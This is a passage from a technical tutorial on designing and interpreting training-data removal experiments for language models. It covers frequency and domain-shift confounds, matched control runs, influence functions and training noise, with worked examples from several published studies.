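| Replace the shared documents with unrelated ones | 50 | 400 | 0 |
| Exchange "France" with "Spain" from documents that do not mention Paris | 150 | 500 | 0 |
| Replace the shared documents with 50 that mention only Paris twice and 50 that mention only France twice | 150 | 500 | 0 |

Swapping country names keeps the total counts of "Paris", "France" and "Spain" unchanged, but like other swaps it adds evidence for wrong answers, in this case by putting "Paris" next to "Spain". Replacement documents that each mention only one of the names avoid this problem and keep the text natural. However, it may be hard to find enough of them with suitable lengths, and they could still help the model guess the answer. The frequencies of other words will also change, so the researcher should still calculate the overall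 divergence.

The two names must also end up in different training sequences. Otherwise the model may use "Paris" in one document as context for "France" in the next. Conversely, two names in one long document may fall in different sequences, so the model never processes them together. Merullo and colleagues therefore counted cooccurrence within sequences. Counts based on whole documents were close to theirs but slightly too high.

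### Counting the tokens a model learns to predict

Masking the loss on a word does not change the text, so the text's divergence from the original is exactly zero. The frequency confound can still be present, because the masked occurrences are no longer prediction targets. If "Paris" appears 10,000 times and a researcher masks 2,000 of those appearances, the name appears in the model's input as often as before, but the model is trained to predict it 20% less often. The model may become less likely to answer "Paris" to any question.

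An experiment that uses masking therefore needs separate counts for the tokens the model reads and the tokens it learns to predict. Replacing a word with a placeholder lowers the word's frequency in both counts. If the placeholder is also masked, it should appear only in the count of tokens read.

Şahin and colleagues' experiment masked repeated phrases, so words that recur within a passage, such as the names of its main characters, would have lost more of their training signal than words that appear once. Their comparison model used random masking, which matched the total amount of masking but not its effect on particular words. This difference is unlikely to explain the collapse in copying, because the copying test used repeated random sequences, but it could affect a test whose answers are names.

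Unmasking other text cannot compensate for masking, because ordinary training already uses every token as a target. The researcher could instead mask competing answers at the same rate. If the experiment masks 20% of the appearances of "Paris", masking 20% of those of "Madrid" and "Lyon" in unrelated documents keeps the three names' relative frequencies as targets the same. All three names still lose some training, so separating that loss from the effect of pairing "Paris" with "France" would require a control run that masks "Paris" equally often in documents without "France".

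## Checking whether the subject matter moved

Two corpora can use the same terms equally often and still cover different subjects. If a researcher replaces guidebooks to Greece with football reports that name Greece and Athens just as often, the model trains on less travel writing and more sport, a change called domain shift. Removing whole documents always risks this, because every term is more common in some subjects, genres and sources than in others.

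For the question of what herpetologists study, Nadkarni and colleagues' BM25 search retrieved advice on school courses for future zoologists and a pet-care page on telling amphibians from reptiles. Removing such documents takes away careers advice and pet care along with the zoology. Replacement text can add to this shift. The replacements here were the lowest-scoring documents, so they were probably about as far from the subjects of the test as the search could find.

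### How much the mix alone can do

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted a 200-billion-token web corpus into 24 topics, such as health or history, and 24 formats, such as tutorials or academic writing. They trained one-billion-parameter models on 29-billion-token samples that mixed these categories in different proportions. Changing only the topic proportions raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of school science, from 62.2% to 70.3%. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, fell from 57.5% to 56.2%, even though they had chosen the proportions partly to suit that test.

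They also studied FineWeb-Edu, a filter that keeps web pages with high educational value. It raised average accuracy on nine tests from 51.6% to 54.2%. They then matched only the filter's proportions of topics and formats, without using it to choose individual pages, and kept up to 84% of the gain. Most of the improvement therefore came from the mix of topics and formats rather than the quality of individual pages.

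### Removing 30% of a corpus

Domain shift complicates one of the best-known removal experiments, from *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022). Kandpal, Deng and colleagues first found that models answer trivia questions better when more training documents are relevant to them. They counted a document as relevant if it mentioned both the main name in the question and the answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

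To test whether the documents caused the difference, the researchers grouped questions by how many relevant documents each had in C4, a web corpus (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on). They picked 100 questions from each group and deleted every document relevant to any of them, which removed about 30% of C4. They then trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model from scratch on the rest and compared it with one trained on the whole corpus. Both were trained for a single pass over their data.

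On questions that originally had few relevant documents, both models did poorly and differed little. On questions that had many, the model trained on the reduced corpus did much worse. Kandpal and colleagues conclude that the link between the number of relevant documents and accuracy is probably causal.

The missing documents very likely explain part of the fall, but shorter training may also have contributed. The researchers did not replace the documents they removed, so the second model trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse overall. To account for this, they examined only the questions whose documents they had removed, but shorter training would have weakened the model on those questions too. The pattern across groups doesn't settle the matter either, because a generally weaker model loses most where the original did well, and the original did well on the questions with many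 documents.

The subject matter also moved most for those questions. A hundred questions with at most 10 relevant documents each account for at most 1,000 deletions, while a hundred with 10,000 to 100,000 each account for one to ten million, less any overlap. Nearly all the deleted text was therefore relevant to well-documented questions, which tend to involve large countries, major cities and famous people. Deleting the documents for one question about London would also remove much text about Britain that could have helped with other questions.

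Much of the deleted text may have been irrelevant to the questions. In a manual check of 300 matched documents, 33% contained the answer, another 27% contained some relevant information, and 40% contained none. If the same proportions held for everything the researchers deleted, they removed about 12% of C4 unnecessarily. The true figure could differ because the check used one document per question, which gave rare subjects as much weight as common ones.

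Comparing the results with accuracy on equally well-documented questions whose documents stayed in the corpus would have helped. If accuracy had fallen on those too, the likely cause would have been shorter training or the change in subject matter.

### Keeping the kind of fact but changing the names

Nadkarni and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether a pair of names matters apart from the subject matter of the documents. They replaced documents that contained both names in a fact, either with unrelated documents or with ones that expressed the same kind of relation without the pair. For Greece and Athens, a replacement of the second kind might say that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. Accuracy fell by a similar amount with both kinds.

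Documents about other capitals did not noticeably restore the model's accuracy on the Greek capital, so training on fewer statements about capitals is unlikely to explain most of the loss. This result is also evidence against a broader change of subject as the cause, to the extent that documents about one capital resemble documents about another.

However, a document about Ottawa does not replace what the model would have learned about Greece. The original documents may have made "Athens" a better guess by describing Greek history, islands and politics. Replacing them also made the names "Greece" and "Athens" rarer. Separating these possible effects from the effect of the pairing would require replacements that include text about Greece that does not mention Athens and text about Athens that does not mention Greece.

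Two opposite effects could also have cancelled out, giving the same result as unrelated text. Keeping the subject of capitals might have helped the model, while repeated statements about Ottawa and Madrid might have made those cities more likely as answers. And the test covered only documents that contain both names. It gives little evidence about the much larger removal of documents with either name, which must have changed the subject matter more.

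The near-constant accuracy on other facts is less reassuring than it seems. The 12 relations cover about 9,250 facts, and the researchers targeted at most 367 at a time. The targets were the facts most sensitive to a change of subject, because the model had just learned them. Most of the other facts were ones it already knew from earlier text or still got wrong. A few hundred steps with less text about Europe would probably not erase the facts it already knew, and accuracy could not fall on those it still got wrong.

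### Filtering a hazardous subject

*Deep Ignorance* tried to keep knowledge relevant to biological weapons out of a model. It changed the subject matter on purpose, so the question was whether the change spread further than intended. It trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens richer in academic papers and worked questions.

Both filters flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms. The strong filter removed all flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of documents in the first stage and 9.36% in the second. The weak filter did the same in the first stage. In the second, it passed flagged documents to a classifier and removed only those the classifier rejected, which made up 4.96% of documents in that stage.

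The filters also differed in what replaced the removed text. In the first stage, the models trained again on some of the kept text until they matched the unfiltered model's token count. If the removed documents were of average length, about 9% of the kept text was used twice. In the weak filter's second stage, the researchers replaced the removed text with flagged documents that the classifier had approved, to keep the share of scientific text about the same.

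They used MMLU, HellaSwag, LAMBADA and PIQA (a test of common sense about physical objects) to look for wider losses. They also scored MMLU without the four subjects closest to the filtered text, and then on only high-school and college biology, which a good filter should leave intact. The table gives accuracy for the unfiltered model and the two filtered ones.

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
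|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard-related biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazard-related biology, options not shown together | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| PIQA | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| LAMBADA | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| HellaSwag | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

Guessing would score 25% on both hazard-related tests, so the filters removed much of the knowledge those tests measure. *Deep Ignorance* reports no apparent net loss outside biology. The strong filter lowered the average score on the four general tests by half a percentage point, and the weak filter raised it by 1.8 points.

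Almost all of the weak filter's gain in average accuracy came from LAMBADA, where accuracy rose by 7 points. There is no obvious reason why removing virology papers would help a model guess the last word of a passage, so either the change in the text had an unplanned effect or scores on this test vary a good deal between runs. On MMLU, accuracy fell by 1.7 points with the strong filter and only 0.1 with the weak filter. The difference could be because approved scientific documents made up for the ones removed, or because the weak filter removed about half as many documents in the second stage.

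Removing the documents may have changed the model in ways that none of these tests would probably detect. Most of the documents came from academic papers and general web pages, and many had little to do with the target, such as a report on oil prices during the Omicron wave of COVID-19, an article about a basketball tournament cut short by the pandemic, and a forum question about protecting .NET software from reverse engineering. A model trained without such text might know less about the economy of 2021 but still do as well on HellaSwag. *Deep Ignorance* acknowledges that the filters may have affected behaviour in ways that standard benchmarks miss.

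### Measuring the shift

A benchmark can reveal a loss only in the subjects it covers. Researchers can look for domain shift more directly by comparing the two corpora and checking how well the two models predict different kinds of text.

#### Shares by source, topic and format

The simplest comparison is a table of how much text comes from each source before and after the change. This works when a corpus records its sources, such as academic papers, code or an encyclopedia. For text collected from the open web, the only source information is a long list of web addresses, so researchers need another way to sort the text.

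Wettig and colleagues have released classifiers for this purpose. They had a large language model label sample pages by topic and format, then trained 140-million-parameter models to reproduce the labels with less compute. Labeling both is useful because topic and format are nearly independent, scoring about 0.10 on a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (one determines the other). Automatic clustering, a common alternative, mostly recovers topic (0.46) and largely misses format (0.13). A researcher who relied on clusters could overlook a removal that shifted the mix from tutorials toward news reports on the same subject.

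The total variation formula for words works equally well for topics, but the researcher should also report each topic separately, because total variation can be small even when a small topic shrinks a lot. If a removal cuts travel from 3% of a corpus to 1.5%, total variation can be as low as 0.015.

Broad categories can also miss part of the change. Wettig and colleagues copied the topic and format proportions produced by a second quality filter, DCLM-fasttext, but got considerably less benefit than the filter itself provided. The filter evidently also selects for something within each category. A removal could, for example, take the most technical documents from every topic and leave the proportions almost unchanged.

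#### A classifier that tells the corpora apart

Another approach, which requires no categories, is to train a classifier to predict which corpus a document came from and test it on held-out documents. The more accurate the classifier is, the more the corpora differ.

Mansour and Heckel (2024) found in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* that a trained classifier can detect differences between datasets that people miss. They trained a 160-million-parameter model to distinguish C4 from FineWeb, two general web corpora built from the same crawl with similar filters. The model was right 87.4% of the time, while two machine learning researchers who had studied examples from both averaged 63%. Reading a sample of removed and replacement documents is therefore a poor way to rule out a shift.

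High accuracy can come from formatting rather than subject matter, though. When Mansour and Heckel removed line breaks, list markers and similar formatting, accuracy fell to 72.4%. A simpler classifier that used only word counts reached 63.5%. Much of the difference between the corpora was in their layout, which depends partly on the program that extracted the text from web pages. A researcher who wants to measure subject matter should remove the formatting first.

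The method needs adjusting for an intervention because the original and changed corpora have most of their documents in common. No classifier can tell which corpus a shared document came from. If it sees equal numbers of documents from each corpus, the best accuracy it can achieve is:

best accuracy = ½ + ½ × total variation between the corpora

Total variation here compares the distributions of whole documents, and it cannot exceed the share of documents the researcher replaced. The largest replacement of documents containing both names changed 4.7% of all documents, so no classifier could be expected to score above 52.4%. That score would look like guessing even if the replacements were very different from the originals. Mansour and Heckel note a similar weakness when two datasets contain the same sources in different proportions.

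Training the classifier on only the removed documents and their replacements, with the target names hidden, is more informative. If it can hardly tell the two sets apart, the replacements are a good match. If it separates them easily, the documents it classifies correctly with the most confidence will help show what else changed.

#### Loss on held-out text

Both methods describe the text, but a shift in the text matters only if it affects the model. To test whether it does, the researcher can set aside documents from each domain before training and compare how well models trained on the original and changed data predict them.

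Mansour and Heckel's results show roughly how sensitive this test is. They trained small models on 3.2 billion tokens from each of seven web corpora and measured perplexity on held-out text from all seven. Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss, and lower is better. On DCLM text, the model trained on DCLM had a perplexity of 32.3, compared with 54.8 for the model trained on C4. On C4 text, the C4 model did better, with 30.5 compared with 41.2 for the DCLM model. A model trained on an equal mixture of all seven corpora came second on every corpus. Some of the gap on DCLM text probably reflects its unusual line breaks, so here too the researcher should format the held-out text uniformly.

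In an experiment on Greece and Athens, the held-out set could include travel writing, European history and sport, but no document that mentions both names. If accuracy on the target fact falls while the loss on all these domains stays the same, domain shift is an unlikely explanation. If the loss on European history also rises, the model has lost more than the link between Greece and Athens, and the size of the rise suggests how seriously to take the confound. But average loss depends heavily on common words, so it can stay almost the same when the model forgets a few specific facts.

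### Filling the gap

After removing documents, researchers can leave the dataset smaller, as Kandpal and colleagues did; repeat some of the remaining text, as in the first stage of *Deep Ignorance*; or add new text, as Nadkarni and colleagues did.

To see how these choices affect the mix, suppose a corpus has 1,000 documents of equal length, 50 of them about travel. A matching rule selects 100 documents for removal, including 40 of the travel documents. The researcher must first screen any new text with the same rule, since otherwise it would bring back what was removed.

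| What fills the gap | Documents trained on | Different documents | Travel documents trained on | Travel share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% |
| Nothing | 900 | 900 | 10 | 1.1% |
| Kept documents, repeated at random | 1,000 | 900 | About 11 | 1.1% |
| New documents, chosen at random | 1,000 | 1,000 | About 11 | 1.1% |
| New documents, matched by topic | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% |

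Repeating the remaining documents restores the amount of training but not the original mix of topics. Adding new text chosen at random doesn't restore the mix either, because the matching rule excludes most travel documents from the new text just as it did from the old. Undoing the shift requires new text that is deliberately matched by topic.

Leaving the gap unfilled is the least attractive choice for a large removal because shorter training could also explain any change in the model. Repeating some of the remaining documents avoids this and needs no extra text, but the model may learn more from the repeated documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, repeating roughly a tenth of the text did no obvious harm to benchmark scores, although no run isolated the effect of repetition. Filling the gap with new text avoids the repetition, if the researcher has enough.

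Matching replacements by topic requires searching far more spare text than the size of the gap suggests. In the example, only 10 of every 1,000 ordinary documents are about travel and also pass the matching rule. If 40 of the 100 replacements must be such documents, finding them means searching about 4,000 new documents. For the removals that replaced up to half of a stretch of training, the next stretch would not have held nearly enough matching documents.

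The closer a replacement is to the removed text, the more likely it is to repeat the same information in other words. A travel article that never names Greece might still describe the Acropolis and the ferries from Piraeus. The approved scientific documents in *Deep Ignorance* could similarly have contained hazardous material that the classifier missed. The scores show no consistent sign of this. The model trained with the weak filter did slightly better than the one trained with the strong filter on one hazard-related test and slightly worse on the other.

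## Building control runs that isolate the intended cause

Counting words and sorting documents by topic can show what else an intervention changed, but not how much those changes affected the model. To help measure that, the researcher does a control run, training a model in the same way on data altered with similar side effects but with the suspected cause left in place. If behaviour changes about as much as it did in the targeted run, the suspected cause probably contributed little to the targeted run's result.

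### What each control rules out

Researchers call each version of an experiment an arm. The table lists the main comparisons for an experiment that removes documents containing both "Paris" and "France".

| Comparison | What the researcher does | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original text, retrained | Repeats the training without changing the text | Retraining alone moved the score |
| Matched random removal | Removes the same amount of comparable text unrelated to Paris or France | Losing any text of that kind would have had the same effect |
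| Lexically similar removal | Removes text that shares words with the test questions but lacks the pairing | The individual words mattered, not the pairing |
| Items that should not change | Tests the targeted model on unrelated questions | The intervention made the model worse in general |

Testing unrelated questions is cheap because it needs no extra training. Each of the other comparisons needs at least one more run.

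Using the original checkpoint as the baseline, instead of retraining on the original text, saves a run but can exaggerate the effect of removing documents. In their multiple-choice experiments, Nadkarni and colleagues chose questions that the model answered correctly at a particular checkpoint, so that checkpoint scored 100% by definition. When they repeated the same stretch of training on the same text, accuracy was only 78.0% to 89.8%. Using the checkpoint as the baseline would have added 10 to 22 points to the apparent effect of removing documents.

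Retraining on the original text may not fully solve this problem. The model probably got some answers right by luck, and training on different text could lose more of those answers than repeating the same text, even if the new text were just as informative. A control run that replaced random documents would show how many are lost this way, but Nadkarni and colleagues did not report one.

A lexically similar control works only if the researcher can separate the words from the suspected cause. This is hard for facts, because documents that share a question's words often state its answer. In a supplementary experiment on ParaRel facts, Nadkarni and colleagues replaced documents chosen by BM25 or DPR instead of those containing both of a fact's names, keeping the number of documents the same. Accuracy fell by a similar amount or less. But GPT-5 judged the BM25 documents about as likely to contain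 the answer as the documents with both names, so this result does not show that the pairing of names was unimportant.

### Subtracting the control's effect

The researcher can combine three arms into a single contrast:

contrast = (targeted − original) − (control − original)

Each term is a score on the same test items. Suppose four models get the following invented scores.

| Arm | Capital-city questions | Chemistry questions |
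|---|---|---|
| Original text, retrained | 90% | 60% |
| Targeted removal | 70% | 57% |
| Matched random removal | 86% | 57% |
| Lexically similar removal | 80% | 57% |

The contrast on capital cities is (70 − 90) − (86 − 90) = −16 points with the random control and (70 − 90) − (80 − 90) = −10 points with the lexically similar control. Both contrasts are zero on chemistry, so the targeted removal did no more general damage than the control removals. Of the 20 points lost on capital cities, about 4 came from losing any text, another 6 from losing text with the same words, and 10 from losing the pairing.

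This breakdown assumes that the effects are additive, which they may not be. Accuracy rarely falls far below chance, so if the loss of text in itself had already brought the model close to chance, losing the pairing could hardly have lowered accuracy further. The subtraction also assumes that the general effect of losing text is the same size in both arms, so the control text should resemble the targeted text in everything except the suspected cause.

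The original score cancels out of the formula, so the contrast is the targeted score minus the control score, 70 − 86 = −16. The researcher still needs the original run to interpret this result, because the contrast would also be −16 if accuracy stayed at 80% after the targeted removal and rose to 96% after the random one. The whole difference would then come from an unexplained gain in the control.

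*Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that took the recorded speech around each of 10 children and removed either the child's own utterances or the same amount of speech at random. The researchers trained models with three random seeds for each version and compared results within the same child and seed, so differences between children could not affect the outcome. Removing the child's own speech made held-out speech harder to predict than random removal did for all 10 children, by an average of 0.257 bits per word.

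Scores on two grammar tests hardly differed between the removals, but this is weak evidence that the children's speech taught the models no grammar. The models scored about 58% on one test and 52% on the other, compared with 50% for guessing, so their scores had little room to fall.

### Why a random control can have an effect of its own

If many documents in a corpus support the target answer, a random control sample will include some of them. The control then partly repeats the intervention, which makes the difference between the two runs too small. Researchers can prevent this by applying the intervention's matching rule to the control sample and excluding every document that matches.

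The Persian experiment in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* did this. The targeted arm removed every sentence that named the subject of a test fact, which was 8.50% of the Persian tokens. The control arm removed 7.79% at random but kept every sentence that named a subject or an object. Accuracy in Persian was 46.6% with the full text, 47.2% in the control arm and 32.4% in the targeted arm, so the contrast was:

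(32.4 − 46.6) − (47.2 − 46.6) = −14.8 points

The control removed 7.79% of the other text but spared the sentences relevant to the tested facts, so the share of those sentences in the remaining text rose by a factor of about 1.08. This could explain the control's small gain of 0.6 points, but so could chance, because that gain is only three of the 500 facts.

The researchers also tested whether accuracy fell because the subjects' names had become too rare. They replaced the removed sentences with neutral ones that contained the names but none of the facts. Accuracy was 28.0%, even lower than when the names were missing, so the loss of the names is unlikely to explain the fall. However, repeating so many similar sentences could itself have done some harm.

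Random changes can also improve a score for less obvious reasons. For example, Chen and colleagues' random-token runs raised in-context learning scores in the larger GPT-2 models. Researchers should therefore report how much the score changed in the control run, rather than assume the change was zero or slightly negative.

#### Choosing the size of the control

One random control can serve several interventions. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied how models learn the unusual English construction in phrases such as "a beautiful five days". They removed all 2,448 examples they could detect in a 100-million-word corpus, then separately removed several related constructions. They repeated some of the remaining text to keep the amount of training constant.

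The random control removed as many utterances as the largest targeted removal (571,874, about 5% of the corpus) but kept all the constructions under study. Models trained on the control text still gave the unusual pattern higher scores than did models trained without the most important related constructions, such as "a few days" and "six months is a long time". The loss of text therefore does not explain the result.

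Removing those two constructions involved only 62,744 utterances, so the control removed roughly nine times as much. An oversized control makes the contrast smaller and the test more cautious if losing random text harms the model, but it exaggerates the effect if losing random text helps. Using a control of the same size as each intervention avoids this uncertainty but requires more training runs.

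Misra and Mahowald also tested whether examples missed by their search could explain what the models still learned. They added 300 scrambled examples to the training text, with the words in an order that English does not allow. This was more than the number of real examples they thought their search had missed. The models learned the scrambled pattern hardly any better than models that had never trained on it, so a few missed examples of the real pattern probably had little effect either.

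### Choosing sentences with influence functions

To remove related constructions, a researcher has to guess which ones matter. Dai and colleagues instead used influence functions, which estimate how removing one training example would change a model's behaviour. TrackStar, the method for tracing facts to documents, belongs to the same family of methods.

Let f be a number that describes the behaviour. The estimated change in f after removing sentence i is:

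change in f ≈ (1/N) × qᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

- N is the number of sentences in the training text.
- gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on sentence i.
- q is the gradient of f, the direction that raises f most quickly.
- H is the Hessian, a table of numbers that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. H⁻¹ is its inverse.

During training, each sentence moves the parameters towards values that predict it well. Without sentence i, the parameters settle at a slightly different point, shifted by H⁻¹gᵢ/N. The shift is larger in directions where the loss curves gently, because moving that way raises the loss on the other sentences less. Multiplying the shift by q gives the change in f.

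Suppose a model has a single parameter, with N = 1,000, q = 3, gᵢ = 2 and H = 0.5. The estimated change is 3 × 2 / (0.5 × 1,000) = 0.012. If the loss curved ten times as sharply (H = 5), the estimated change would be 0.0012.

Dai and colleagues wanted f to measure grammatical preference. They used pairs of sentences from BLiMP, a benchmark in which one sentence of each pair is grammatical and the other is not. Accuracy would not work as f because it jumps between right and wrong, which leaves no useful gradient. They used a smooth alternative:

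f = average of −log σ(log p(grammatical sentence) − log p(ungrammatical sentence))

The function σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. A lower f means a stronger preference for the grammatical sentences, so a training sentence is helpful if removing it would raise f. Pairs on which the model's preference is weak or wrong count for more than those it confidently gets right.

For a model with 67 million parameters, the full Hessian would have about 4.5 quadrillion entries, so Dai and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the network layer by layer. They also divided each score by a measure of the sentence's gradient size, so that a few sentences with very large gradients would not dominate the ranking.

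#### Why the scores need checking

The formula assumes that training stopped at the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss, which is not true of language models. It also scores each sentence separately. If a hundred sentences contain the same information, each may get a low score because the model could still learn it from the other ninety-nine, even though removing all hundred would have a large effect.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested how often the highest-ranked sentences contained the grammatical construction they were supposed to explain. In the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, up to 86% of the top 10 sentences for quantifiers after "there", as in "there are few cars", contained the construction. For words such as "himself", the best method reached only 30%, though the share was higher in models trained on less text. A simple BM25 word search found sentences with the right construction every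 time. Many of the other highly ranked sentences were related to the grammar, so they were not necessarily errors. Retraining without these sentences can show whether they helped the model learn the construction or ranked highly because of a poor estimate, which the ranking alone cannot show.

### Fifteen grammatical patterns with matched controls

Dai and colleagues trained five reference models on 2.44 million Wikipedia sentences, varying only the starting parameters. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they used the filters from Filtered Corpus Training to set aside direct examples, ranked the other sentences by influence, and removed the top 60,000, about 2.5% of the corpus. They retrained each model with its original starting parameters and data order.

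They ranked the sentences using one set of BLiMP pairs and tested the retrained models on a separate set. This matters because a ranking can fit peculiarities of the pairs used to produce it. But both sets come from the same templates, so they have more in common than unrelated test sentences would.

To build the random control, the researchers matched every removed sentence with another of the same length and similar average word frequency. They calculated the frequency measure as:

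mean log frequency = average over the sentence's words of log(share of the word in the corpus)

They chose one sentence at random from the 10 available sentences of the same length with the closest averages. They used no sentence twice and excluded direct examples and the 60,000 influential sentences. Both arms lost the same number of sentences of nearly the same length, so the slight shortening of training cancels out when the arms are compared.

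Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the matched ones for every pattern in all five models. Averaged over the models, the extra drop ranged across patterns from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. For two patterns, the researchers also removed only the top 20,000 sentences. This produced about 60% of the extra drop from removing 60,000, so the most highly ranked sentences had more effect per sentence.

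The random-removal control noticeably changed some results. On verbs that agree with a subject containing a relative clause, as in "boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer", accuracy was 73.6% in the reference models, 64.2% after the targeted removal and 76.5% after the random one. The targeted removal therefore lowered accuracy by 12.3 points relative to the control, compared with 9.4 points relative to the reference models. Across all 15 patterns, the random removal changed accuracy by between −4.7 and +3.0 points.

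#### Sentences with the same words

For the lexically similar control, Dai and colleagues used BM25 to find the 60,000 sentences that shared the most vocabulary with the BLiMP pairs, again excluding direct examples. Removing them changed accuracy by less than five points for 14 of the 15 patterns. The exception was the use of words such as "ever" in questions, where accuracy fell from 31.0% to 22.8%. Removing the influential sentences instead lowered it to 3.7%. Shared vocabulary therefore does not explain most of the effect.

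#### Direct examples

Five patterns had at least 60,000 direct examples, so the researchers could remove the same number of those. The table gives each arm's accuracy, with the patterns ordered by how much of their direct evidence the researchers removed. The percentages in the second column follow from the number of direct examples in the corpus.

| Pattern | Direct examples removed | Original text | Random | Direct | Influential indirect |
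|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement across a prepositional phrase | 13% | 90.1% | 90.1% | 90.0% | 80.4% |
| Agreement with regular and irregular plurals | 21% | 92.6% | 93.1% | 92.3% | 89.9% |
| Quantifiers such as "at least" | 34% | 74.6% | 72.5% | 71.3% | 40.1% |
| Passives | 57% | 86.9% | 86.6% | 84.0% | 80.8% |
| Agreement across a relative clause | 87% | 73.6% | 76.5% | 69.1% | 64.2% |

Removing direct examples did less damage than removing indirect sentences in every case. But the comparison favours the indirect sentences, because the researchers chose those for their influence and the direct ones at random. They also left many direct examples in place. Compared with the random control, the drop from removing direct examples rises steadily down the table, from 0.1 points to 7.4, as the share removed increases. Five patterns are too few to establish a rule, but the trend suggests that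 the small effects came partly from removing too small a share of the direct examples. The results therefore do not show that a typical direct example teaches the model less than a typical indirect one.

#### Patterns that should not change

Dai and colleagues also tested every retrained model on the other 14 patterns. Compared with the reference models, removing the influential sentences for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points and on the other patterns by a median of 0.3 points. The sentences were therefore not just generally useful for learning English.

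Closely related patterns did affect each other. Removing the evidence for agreement in phrases such as "this mouse" lowered the model's score on agreement in phrases with an adjective, such as "this upset child", by about 8 points, and the reverse removal had a similar effect. The two sets of 60,000 sentences overlapped by 38%. A researcher who had used one pattern as the unrelated test for the other might have wrongly concluded that the removal did general damage. The unrelated items should depend on different evidence, but the model should score well enough on them for a drop to be detectable.

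#### Scores below guessing

The largest effects are the hardest to interpret. For the five patterns with the biggest extra drops, from 28.6 to 44.4 points, accuracy after the targeted removal was below the 50% expected from guessing, and in one case it fell from 55.4% to 6.3%. A model that had only lost its knowledge of a pattern would tend to score nearer 50%. A score of 6.3% means the model consistently preferred the ungrammatical sentences.

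The selection method could have pushed accuracy on some patterns below 50%. It removes sentences that favour the grammatical member of each pair and keeps those that favour the ungrammatical one, so the remaining text favours the ungrammatical member. Random removal takes both kinds of sentence and cannot reproduce this imbalance. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that, for patterns the models had not learned well, the removal may just have shifted preferences tied to BLiMP's sentence templates. The other 10 patterns stayed above 50%, with extra drops of 3.2 to 17.4 points, and are better evidence that the removed sentences supported the grammar.

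### What matching on length and frequency leaves out

Two sentences can have the same length and average word frequency but differ in almost everything else. One might be a line of dialogue about a marriage and the other a description of a railway. Their individual word frequencies can also differ, because a very common word and a very rare one can have the same average as two moderately common ones.

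The influential sentences differed from the matched ones in syntax. Dai and colleagues broke each filter into its structural conditions, such as a "that" clause or a subject containing a relative clause, and counted how many each sentence met. Across the 11 patterns that allowed this comparison, the influential sentences met the conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the matched ones. When the hypothesis is about grammar, a difference in syntax is part of the proposed cause, so the control should not remove it.

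Topic is more of a problem. Sentences such as "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" may be more common in articles about people than in articles about places. If the influential sentences came disproportionately from biographies, part of the extra drop could come from losing biographical writing. The small effect on other patterns makes this less likely but does not rule it out, because some patterns could depend on biographies more than others.

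A stricter control would also match on topic, for example by drawing each control sentence from the same article or another on the same subject. To test whether syntax was responsible, the researcher could remove sentences that meet the same structural conditions but have low influence scores. If removing them did little damage, the structural conditions alone would not explain why the influential sentences mattered. But each added requirement shrinks the pool of possible matches, so the researcher may have to accept worse matches on length or frequency.

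A control run cannot correct a mistake in the definition of the target. The filters for some patterns match only words from BLiMP's lists, so some of the supposedly indirect evidence for these patterns was the target construction with different words. For example, "those products" counted as indirect evidence for agreement because "products" was not on the list. Dai and colleagues did not check a sample by hand, so the size of this error is unknown.

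Their results also come from one type of model with 67 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia. Validating the method required retraining 270 models, which took about 5,700 GPU-hours, compared with 190 for the influence scores. Repeating every arm for a much larger model would take a great deal of computing time, and the researchers caution that larger models may draw on different kinds of sentences.

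## Measuring the effect against training noise

Comparing a targeted run with a control run is informative only if their scores differ by more than those of two runs of the same experiment would. These run-to-run differences are called training noise, and a comparison between two runs contains the noise of both. If each run's score has a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points.

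### Why identical runs differ

Nadkarni and colleagues repeated a stretch of training exactly and still got different results, which they attribute to splitting the work across many GPUs. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit of the sum. That order can vary when many GPUs combine their parts of a gradient.

Training amplifies these tiny differences. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) tested this on small image and language models by changing one parameter by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows. Performance then varied roughly as much as it did with different starting parameters or a different data order.

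In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied partly trained networks, disturbed one copy and trained both identically. Changing a single parameter early in training reliably made the copies diverge, but the effect weakened quickly as the change came later. An experiment that resumes from a late checkpoint should therefore have less noise than one that trains from scratch.

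Controlling one source of randomness does little to reduce noise if others remain. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the loss of a 300-million-parameter model had a standard deviation of 0.0076 across five runs that differed only in their starting parameters, and 0.0072 across five that differed only in data order. Varying both gave 0.0082, compared with the 0.0105 or so expected if the two sources added up independently. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) cites earlier work which concluded that controlling randomness is worthwhile only if researchers do it at every level of the hardware and software.

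Even if training were perfectly repeatable, a single pair of runs would not be conclusive, because any edit would cause the kind of drift seen in the single-passage experiment, whatever text it introduced. Repeated runs and control edits are still needed to separate that drift from the effect of the content.

### How large the noise is

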